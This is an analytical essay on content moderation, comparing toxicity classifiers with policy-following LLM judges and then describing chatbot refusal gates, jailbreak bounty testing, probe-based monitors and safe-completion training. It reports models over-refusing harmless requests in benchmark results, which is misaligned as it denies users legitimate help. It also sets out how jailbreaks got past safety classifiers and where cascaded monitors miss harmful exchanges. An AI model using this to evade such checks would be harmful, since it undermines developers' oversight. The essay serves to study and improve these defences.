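Online platforms used classifiers to screen posts years before developers added safeguards to chatbots. Some platforms are now switching to language models that are given a written policy. Moderation therefore offers a longer record of how classifiers and text generators behave, and some of the few tests that run both on the same texts.

### Ten years of Perspective

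The best-known moderation classifier is Perspective, which Google's unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service. A website sends it a comment and in about a tenth of a second gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, plus scores for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

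Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective API. Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool, and it attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one participant recommends replacing it with a language-model feature because each community can adapt that feature to its own norms.

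Jigsaw's Perspective classifier never had a policy that a community could adapt. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either half of that definition. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept than the definition its users had read.

Jigsaw also scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If the scores were well calibrated on that dataset, then by the base-rate formula a score of 0.90 would mean about a 0.32 probability that a comment is toxic on a forum where only 5% of comments are. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often didn't report how they had chosen their threshold.

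The biggest problem was that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain it, since slurs and coded language change. But when another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark, although the models' outputs had not changed. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat such a check on new text, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing snippets.

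Using a language model with a written policy solves the first of these problems, because anyone can read the definition the model is supposed to apply. It doesn't solve the last one if another company hosts the model and can replace it.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to three classifiers and four LLM judges. The classifiers were Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, which are all old models now.

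The researchers built the hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of about 55 hateful phrases, and either no ending or one of 70 endings that incite hostility. This produced 958,500 sentences, in which every group appears with exactly the same abuse. They added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

Mistral's classifier gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, and Perspective gave them 0.51. The four LLM judges fell between the two, from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Mistral Large. The classifiers therefore differed from one another more than the judges did, and a platform could have inferred little about how strict a system was from whether it was a classifier or a judge.

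The gaps also depended on the target. For sentences about "woke people", the average scores ranged from 0.42 (OpenAI's classifier) to 0.94 (Mistral's). OpenAI's classifier gave the same abuse an average of 0.81 when aimed at Christians, while Mistral's average hardly changed. Across the seven systems, the standard deviation of the average scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed most on groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender, and least on those defined by education, class or interests, such as animal rights activists.

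A score of 0.5 can mean different things in different systems. OpenAI's classifier appeared to flag everything above 0.40 and Mistral's everything above 0.629, so a sentence that scored 0.5 on both would have been flagged only by OpenAI's. The judges had no fixed threshold. Fasching and Lelkes asked them for a yes-or-no verdict and a score, then estimated the score at which "yes" became more likely than "no". For Mistral Large, that score was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A platform that applied one threshold to a judge's scores would therefore get different decisions from the judge's own verdicts.

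The study measures disagreement, and for most of the hateful sentences it doesn't show which system was right. Many platforms protect religion but not political outlook, and OpenAI's classifier was right to treat the two groups differently under such a policy. The positive sentences are a better test of error. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's classifier and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's classifier scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. The high scores look like the identity-term shortcut again, though some platforms would want to remove praise for white nationalists.

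When a positive sentence contained a racial slur against Black people, Claude's averages ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and those of OpenAI's classifier from 0.02 to 0.14. Either could be correct, since a rule might ban the word outright or make an exception for friendly uses, and the researchers had deliberately given the judges no definition of hate speech. The experiment therefore compares the systems' default standards for hate speech. The main attraction of an LLM judge is that a platform can replace the default standard with its own rule, so the next question is whether judges follow that rule.

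### When the rule is new

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 language models. In the first task, a model is given 1,400 texts and a list of twelve kinds of violation, and must identify every violation in each text. Of the 980 harmful texts, 81% contain more than one violation.

The models detected common violations but missed rarer ones in the same text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels, and 0.54 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each kind of violation. To illustrate the gap, suppose a judge has an F1 of 0.90 on insults, with 575 examples, and 0.30 on drug abuse, with 34. If precision equals recall for each, its micro-F1 is 0.87 and its macro-F1 is 0.60. Macro-F1 is also less certain because the rare violations have so few examples.

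If any violation is enough to remove a post, missing a second one doesn't change the outcome, but it matters when violations have different consequences. If a judge reports an insult but misses graphic violence in the same post, the user might get a warning when the policy calls for removing the post.

The second task has 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, written for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a forum for programmers. Anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. For instance, the esports rules forbid insults about gender but permit ordinary trash talk. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the best average F1 scores, but these were well below the scores on the first task. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models react to offensive words even when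 the rules they are given allow those words.

That is plausible, but a fall in precision is weak evidence for it. The shopping rules forbid all insults and so cover at least 591 of the texts. The esports rules can cover at most about 500, and probably fewer, by the benchmark's counts. If 45% of the texts broke the shopping rules and 18% broke the esports rules, the precision of a judge with the same recall and false positive rate under both would fall from 0.72 to 0.41 because violations were rarer. A cleaner test would judge each insult under a rule that forbids it and a rule that permits it, and count how often the verdict changes.

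Two worked examples in the prompt raised the average F1 on this task by 0.03 across six models, and by 0.07 under the programmers' rules. Written reasoning had mixed effects. When Dong and colleagues turned on DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning mode, its macro-F1 on the first task fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but its F1 under the changing rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65. The average wait rose from 10 to 70 seconds. With reasoning on, GLM-4.5, another open model, did slightly worse on both tasks.

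Dong and colleagues left out two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, because the models gave no usable answer to 58% and 92% of the texts in the first task, respectively. Most of these failures were empty outputs, which the researchers count as refusals.

The labels are another weak point. DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o chose them by vote, and people decided only when all three disagreed. The same three models were then tested against those labels. This may have helped them only slightly, since GLM-4.5 did not vote and did about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 on the first task.

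### The price of changing a classifier's mind

Dong and colleagues didn't test trained classifiers, but on their second task, a classifier that never receives the policy would give each text the same score under all four sets of rules.

To change a classifier's behaviour, a developer has to relabel the examples and retrain it. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per example, relabelling 20,000 examples takes about 167 hours, or a month of one person's work, not counting checks for mistakes. If only one rule changes, most of the old labels can stay, but someone still has to find the examples the change affects. A judge that can apply the new rule the same day, even with some errors, may do less damage than a classifier that accurately applies the old one for another month.

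OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies for its internal Safety Reasoner, on which it modelled gpt-oss-safeguard, and adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are. This takes less time than retraining a classifier. Developers can also share policies as text. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

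OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracy results for these models on three tests. In the first, a model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if it judges the text correctly under every policy. The second uses a moderation dataset from 2022, and the third uses ToxicChat.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
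| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on each policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each one. The column also shows that training a model specifically to apply policies helps a great deal, since each gpt-oss-safeguard model is a further-trained version of the gpt-oss model of the same size.

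The table doesn't include a trained classifier, and OpenAI gives no figures for its finding that a classifier trained on enough good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI recommends a dedicated classifier for "more complex risks", whereas the announcement recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for nuanced areas that small classifiers handle poorly. Both recommendations can be right if the hard part is writing the rule down. Experts may agree on thousands of borderline cases without being able to state the principle behind their decisions, and a classifier can learn from those cases. Where the principle is easy to state and examples are scarce, a written policy should work better.

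### Judges as teachers

A developer could also combine the two by training a small classifier on examples labeled by LLM judges. A policy change would then require computing time instead of a month of reviewing. Jeon, Medler and colleagues tried this at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026).

The dataset contained 563,216 prompt-response pairs from 16 language models. Seven automated judges voted on whether each response was harmful. Five were language models given instructions, and two were the verdict-token guards Llama Guard 3 and 4. The majority verdict became the training label for two encoders from the open Ettin family, with 150 million and 400 million parameters.

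The judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.23. Their disagreement was systematic, since judges that checked for compliance with the request voted "harmful" in cases where guards with a fixed list of harms did not. Two judges that both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in their instructions had a kappa of only 0.03.

The test set contained 42,899 responses to prompts from two other benchmarks. The table gives each component's results, with the model behind each LLM judge in brackets.

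| Component | F1 | Harmful cases missed | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.767 | 20.8% | 5.1% |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.706 | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.615 | 49.3% | 3.1% |
| Ettin encoder, 150M | 0.547 | 42.2% | 4.8% |
| Ettin encoder, 400M | 0.449 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 65.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.319 | 0.6% | 25.1% |
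| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 55.3% | 9.1% |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.289 | 10.0% | 25.1% |

The encoders ranked above both Llama Guards and below the three best judges. Two of those three follow the official procedures of the benchmarks that supplied the test prompts, which probably helped them. The third, SorryBench, did well with GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so a judge's instructions seem to matter at least as much as its size.

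On the same machine, the small encoder handled 245 cases a second with a median delay of 3.6 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 4 handled 1.3 cases a second with a median delay of 718 milliseconds. At the machine's rental price of $22.03 an hour, a million cases would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4.

The accuracy figures are much less reliable, partly because of how Jeon and colleagues cleaned their training data. For one version of each encoder, they dropped every case in which one to four of the seven judges voted "harmful". That removed 45% of the data and necessarily raised kappa, to about 0.8. Training a classifier on the remaining data leaves out the unclear cases, which are the ones platforms most need help with.

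Jeon and colleagues take the results as a sign that noisy labels limit accuracy more than the encoders do. On test cases where the judges largely agreed, the larger encoder had an F1 of 0.900 after training on the cleaned data and 0.851 after training on all the data. But it ranked cases better after training on all the data (an AUPRC of 0.960 against 0.922), and the smaller encoder showed the same pattern. The encoders apparently learned something from the contested cases, and a different threshold might have closed the gap in F1.

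The test labels are a more serious problem, because they describe the prompt and not the response. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful prompts and declines 90 of them. A perfect classifier of responses would flag only the other ten, so its recall against these labels would be 10%. A classifier that ignored the response and flagged every harmful prompt would score 100%. The test therefore rewards the same shortcut that led some guards to flag polite refusals in Lek and colleagues' experiment.

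The labels are also odd. The share of cases labelled harmful can be calculated by multiplying the share flagged by precision and dividing by recall, and for most components in the table it is about 4.8%. That is very low for prompts from benchmarks designed to provoke harmful answers. I would put little weight on the ranking, but the measurements of cost and delay don't depend on the labels.

### Error rates and reasons under EU law

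The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated moderation and to give users reasons for individual decisions. A classifier is better suited to the first duty and a text generator to the second.

Platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a template for these reports, with separate rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of each classifier or other system that removes content automatically. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first reports in the common format came out in February 2026, and the largest platforms must publish new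 ones at least every six months.

Accuracy is the least useful of the three figures. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, a component that removed nothing would be 99.99% accurate. Precision is easy to estimate, because reviewers can check a sample of removed posts. If they checked 400 posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, they would read 9,600 posts per report and know the precision for each language to within about five percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate, because it depends on the rare harmful posts that the component left up.

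Either kind of component can meet this duty, since the figures depend only on its verdicts. A fixed classifier makes it easier, because a measurement from January still describes the same component in June, even if the posts have changed. An LLM judge is attractive because its policy is easy to change, but a platform that edits the policy every month has to measure more often, since each figure describes a component that was in use for only a few weeks.

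Published appeals offer a partial check on these figures. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a jump in Meta's removals. If Meta had started removing more innocent posts, both appeals and successful appeals would probably have increased. But many people never appeal wrongful removals, and these numbers don't include posts that a platform wrongly leaves up.

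Any service that hosts users' content must give reasons whenever it removes or restricts a post. Under Article 17 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the service must state whether automated means played a part, which law or contract term it relied on, why the post falls under it, and how the user can contest the decision.

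Ordinary software can fill in the parts about automation and appeals. A classifier can supply the ground if each of its labels corresponds to one rule. Perspective's toxicity score wouldn't be enough unless the platform had a rule against toxicity as Jigsaw defined it. A classifier struggles to explain the decision. It can trigger a standard sentence for each label, which will match the rule but may be too general to help someone whose post was borderline. An LLM judge can point to the words that broke the rule, but it can also invent a reason, which is worse in a legal notice than giving a bland one. A platform can limit the risk by taking the name of the rule from a fixed list, letting the judge write only the explanation, and using a program to check any quotation against the post.

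Incomplete verdicts also cause trouble in content moderation. If a judge reports an insult but misses a second violation, the author may remove the insult, post again and have the new post removed for the violation they were never told about.

### From posts to conversations

AI developers already make heavy use of content moderation tools. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data. Using the same classifier for both hides its mistakes. If Perspective wrongly scores friendly uses of a reclaimed slur as toxic, the filter removes them from the training data, the model seldom writes anything like them, and Perspective then rates the model as safer.

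The main reason for caution is that posts and conversations do harm in different ways. An abusive post hurts the people who read it, so its wording is good evidence of harm. Someone who swears at a chatbot hurts nobody, while a polite question about a toxin may be dangerous if the chatbot answers it. A component that has learned to recognize hostility is of little use for detecting that kind of question. Even among systems given a written policy, results on one kind of text don't predict results on another. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored three points higher than GPT-5 Thinking on the 2022 dataset but nearly two points lower on ToxicChat, which consists of questions to a chatbot.

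The meaning of a conversation is also spread over more text than that of a comment. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, which is enough for most insults. Jeon and colleagues' encoders read only the last question and answer. When the harmful purpose was divided among several earlier turns, the smaller encoder missed 51% of the cases labelled harmful, compared with 42% overall. The larger one missed 12%, but some of that improvement comes from flagging more cases in general, since it flagged almost three times as many overall. The judges also had trouble with these conversations, and their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.10).

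The lessons about rules and versions carry over to chatbots much better, because they don't depend on who wrote the text. Like a forum that used Perspective, a chatbot developer who buys a guard adopts somebody else's definition of harm and needs to know when that definition changes. Policies for chatbots may change more often than those for forums. Anthropic, for example, changed its rules on biology within months of Fable 5's launch.

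## Refusal gates that block a request or an answer

A chatbot's refusal gate has to act before the user reads the answer, whereas a forum can remove an abusive post after an hour and still prevent most of the harm. The gate also has to keep pace with the model. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a gate that checks every token has 20 milliseconds for each one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built gates for Anthropic's Claude models, write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a practical gate must let the answer start promptly and appear word by word, add only a reasonable amount of computation, and seldom stop a legitimate request.

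Some people also deliberately try to get past a gate. If a gate stops 99% of one person's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. But a single success may not help that person much. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. By this standard, a gate can let through an occasional answer and still be useful.

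### Inside the model or outside it

A model that has learned to refuse needs no second network, adds no delay and can use the whole conversation to decide. Its weakness is that the user is addressing the same component that makes the decision. It also has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms has to retrain the model. With an external classifier, the developer can move the threshold or replace the classifier without changing the model.

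In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts by itself and more than 95% with classifiers checking its inputs and outputs. The 14% figure does not apply to plainly worded harmful requests. People who study the classifiers might get past them more often than these automated attempts did.

External gates may be less sensitive to the instructions an app gives its model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, then repeated 36 of them on five models with differently worded system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation). Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies.

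Across the main set, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's service as a whole, not to the Claude models' own judgment. The stated reason for 99.8% of the Claude refusals was a safety policy, and on a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, every Claude refusal came from a filter around the model. The stability of these refusals does not show that they were accurate.

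### Rules that become training data

Anthropic's first published gates, from January 2025, use a text generator only to create training examples for their classifiers. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translated and paraphrased them. Because the examples are generated, people don't have to relabel anything when the rules change.

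The input classifier is a verdict-token guard. The output classifier is a language model with a classification head, which estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. One version of its training uses the highest score so far instead of the current one. This matches how the gate works in practice, where a low score on a later token can't undo a decision to stop the answer.

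Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. A programming error caused one apparent success by letting up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained a second version on smaller models. This version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 95% figure also comes from this version. Human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, which was stricter than the version with an acceptable refusal rate and compute use.

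### Judging the answer with the request

A classifier that reads only answers can lack the context needed to judge whether they are harmful. For example, "Double the amount and leave it overnight" is good advice about bread dough but might be dangerous advice about something else. If a classifier reads only requests, its decision can't take into account what the answer will contain.

In the January 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then rereads it along with the answer as the answer grows. They later added a first stage that used little compute, and finally made that stage a probe. People tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons past each version. A method counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions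 with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

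The case for the exchange classifier rests on its 2 failures against 13 for the other design. Its failure rate per query was about half as high, but with numbers this small, it would have had two failures or fewer about a quarter of the time even if the two designs were equally vulnerable. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the rewards before testing the cascade. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

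The evidence on cost is much firmer. The final system is over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four, and about 29 times cheaper than the older design. If the older design still adds 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as it did in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. Some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software rather than the design.

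The often-quoted fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% needs a similar adjustment because it comes from comparing different versions on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

Reading the request along with the answer could have caused more false alarms. In Lek and colleagues' experiment, several guards flagged safe answers more often when the answers followed an unsafe request. The exchange classifier refused about half as often as the separate classifiers, so any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit in ordinary traffic. But few ordinary requests are harmful, so we can learn little from this figure about how the classifier treats polite refusals of harmful requests.

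### How the probe reads sixteen tokens at once

The probe calculates a raw score z for every token from the main model's activations, and then averages the latest 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose a pharmacology answer mentions a toxin once. That token scores 8, and the 15 tokens before it score −2. A score of 8 alone corresponds to a 0.9997 probability of harm, but the average of all 16 scores is −1.4, a probability of 0.20, so the answer continues. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 0.88.

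Averaging slows the response a little. If a text turns harmful and its scores jump from −2 to 2, the average becomes positive at the ninth harmful token, a delay of less than a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second. In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with a running average that gives older tokens steadily less weight, because the system then needs to store only one number.

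Training has a further difficulty. People and programs label whole exchanges, but most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges share their first 200 tokens and only one goes on to become harmful. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for all 200 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by

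wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, the weighting puts most of the penalty on the worst false alarm. That suits a gate, which needs only one false alarm to cut off an answer.

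Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

### Why two scores are better than one

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers.

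Averaging two components' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. If two scores have random errors of the same size with correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a single score. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes 5% of the variance, and with 0.4 it removes 30%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is plausible because both external classifiers work from the text, while the probe uses what the main model computed as it wrote the answer.

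In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The system then decides on the combined score

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, and the probability of harm falls from 0.88 to 0.44. The classifier can thus correct the probe's false alarms, which matters because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. But the system still misses harmful exchanges that the probe scores low, because the classifier never runs on them.

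The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which could make the combinations look better than they are. The effect is probably small for the probe combined with the larger classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well.

### Harmless requests that get refused

The share of live requests that a gate flags includes correct flags, so it gives only an upper limit on the rate of false refusals. It also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Researchers therefore test for false refusals with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 such prompts, written by hand, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000.

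*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested the trained refusals of 21 open models. These are the results for five of them, all small and none recent, on OR-Bench, which also contains toxic prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
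| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen did well on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. OR-Bench, by contrast, had found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate trade-off, but it does show that some developers avoid one. For a single classifier, moving the threshold still trades one kind of error for the other.

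On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44%. Some of these mistakes look like the old identity-term shortcut, in which a model treats the mention of a group as a sign of harm. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama 3 8B refused to answer a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish.

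When a model trained to refuse harmful requests also has a separate guard, the false refusals add up. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) presents a guard for diffusion language models that combines a score for the prompt with a score for the response. The model refused 15.56% of harmless XSTest prompts with the guard and 12.22% without it. The model's own training therefore caused most of the refusals, and the guard blocked about 4% of the prompts the model would otherwise have answered. The guarded system refused only 0.74% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, so a developer who tested it only on those tasks would have missed the problem.

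Anthropic reports that Fable 5 itself very rarely over-refuses prompts about the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, yet it launched the model behind a classifier that caught almost all biology content. The classifier deliberately blocks some content that is very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Such a refusal is a false positive for the user, but it is what the developer intended. Making the classifier more accurate won't remove these refusals unless the developer also narrows the margin.

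Refusals are also hard to score in biology. In Weidener and colleagues' test, models refused anywhere from under 1% to about 95% of the same requests. Each task came in three versions, aimed at a benign human protein, a protein from a hazardous organism, or one from a toxin or an even more tightly controlled pathogen. The score was the refusal rate for the most hazardous version minus the rate for the benign one. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of requests, so it can't have scored above about 0.15.

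This measure rewards refusal based on the target's name rather than on harm. One of the hazardous requests is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, but a scientist might want such a protein for an antidote or a detector. A model could do well by learning another shortcut, a list of dangerous organisms. Still, wrong refusals are clearly disruptive in this field, because when a language model coordinates a chain of design programs, one refusal stops every later step.

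### Answering part of the question

A yes-or-no gate suits requests that are entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable. Many scientific and security questions are neither, because a general explanation would help a student while detailed instructions would also help an attacker. A gate that classifies the request has to allow both kinds of answer or refuse both, usually based on a guess about the user's intent.

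Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how fragile such guesses are. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in reply to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks, and refused a more suspicious-sounding question that asked for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training so that it judged the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each, the reward is

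r = h × s,

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. If the two scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would earn 1, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1. Multiplication removes that reward. A request with no safe partial answer still gets a refusal, but with a reason and, where possible, an alternative.

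OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled experiment, it compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completions gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe answers otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe answers averaged more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from adding something helpful to refusals, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark.

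Human ratings are more persuasive. People compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. "More helpful" is the share of comparisons each model won outright.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
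| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the overall rate of such harm fell by more than 65%. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to safe completions alone. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safety was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

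The case against relying on bare refusals is strong. A limited answer is better than none for the many people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, and the controlled experiment found little or no loss of safety from giving one.

### When the gate itself writes

A safe completion combines the gate and the answer, so a model can correctly decide to give a limited answer and still include too much detail in any sentence, whereas a classifier that correctly blocks a request reveals nothing. An answer that goes slightly too far, with h = 1 and s = 0.7, gets a reward of 0.7, more than the 0.6 for the fully compliant overview. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably less severe.

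The limited answer can also be false. Yuan and colleagues define a reward with two parts, neither of which explicitly covers factual accuracy. A fabricated safety precaution could be worse than a refusal, since someone may follow it. The user may also mistake a partial answer for a complete one unless it includes a notice that something was left out.

Harmful answers are harder to count than refusals. In Weidener and colleagues' test, nine of 18 leading models often hedged on the most hazardous requests but helped anyway. A measure that records only refusals can't distinguish a careful partial answer from a dangerous one with a warning attached. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every response, and the two graders reported similar rates of false refusal but substantially different rates of harmful compliance. Developers can thus measure a yes-or-no gate's false alarms fairly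 reliably, but their measurements of how safe written answers are depend more on the grader.

Yuan and colleagues' prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so their results don't show how well safe completions withstand months of deliberate attack. Safe completions again leave the decision to the model the user is talking to, and developers have no threshold to tighten if someone finds a weakness.

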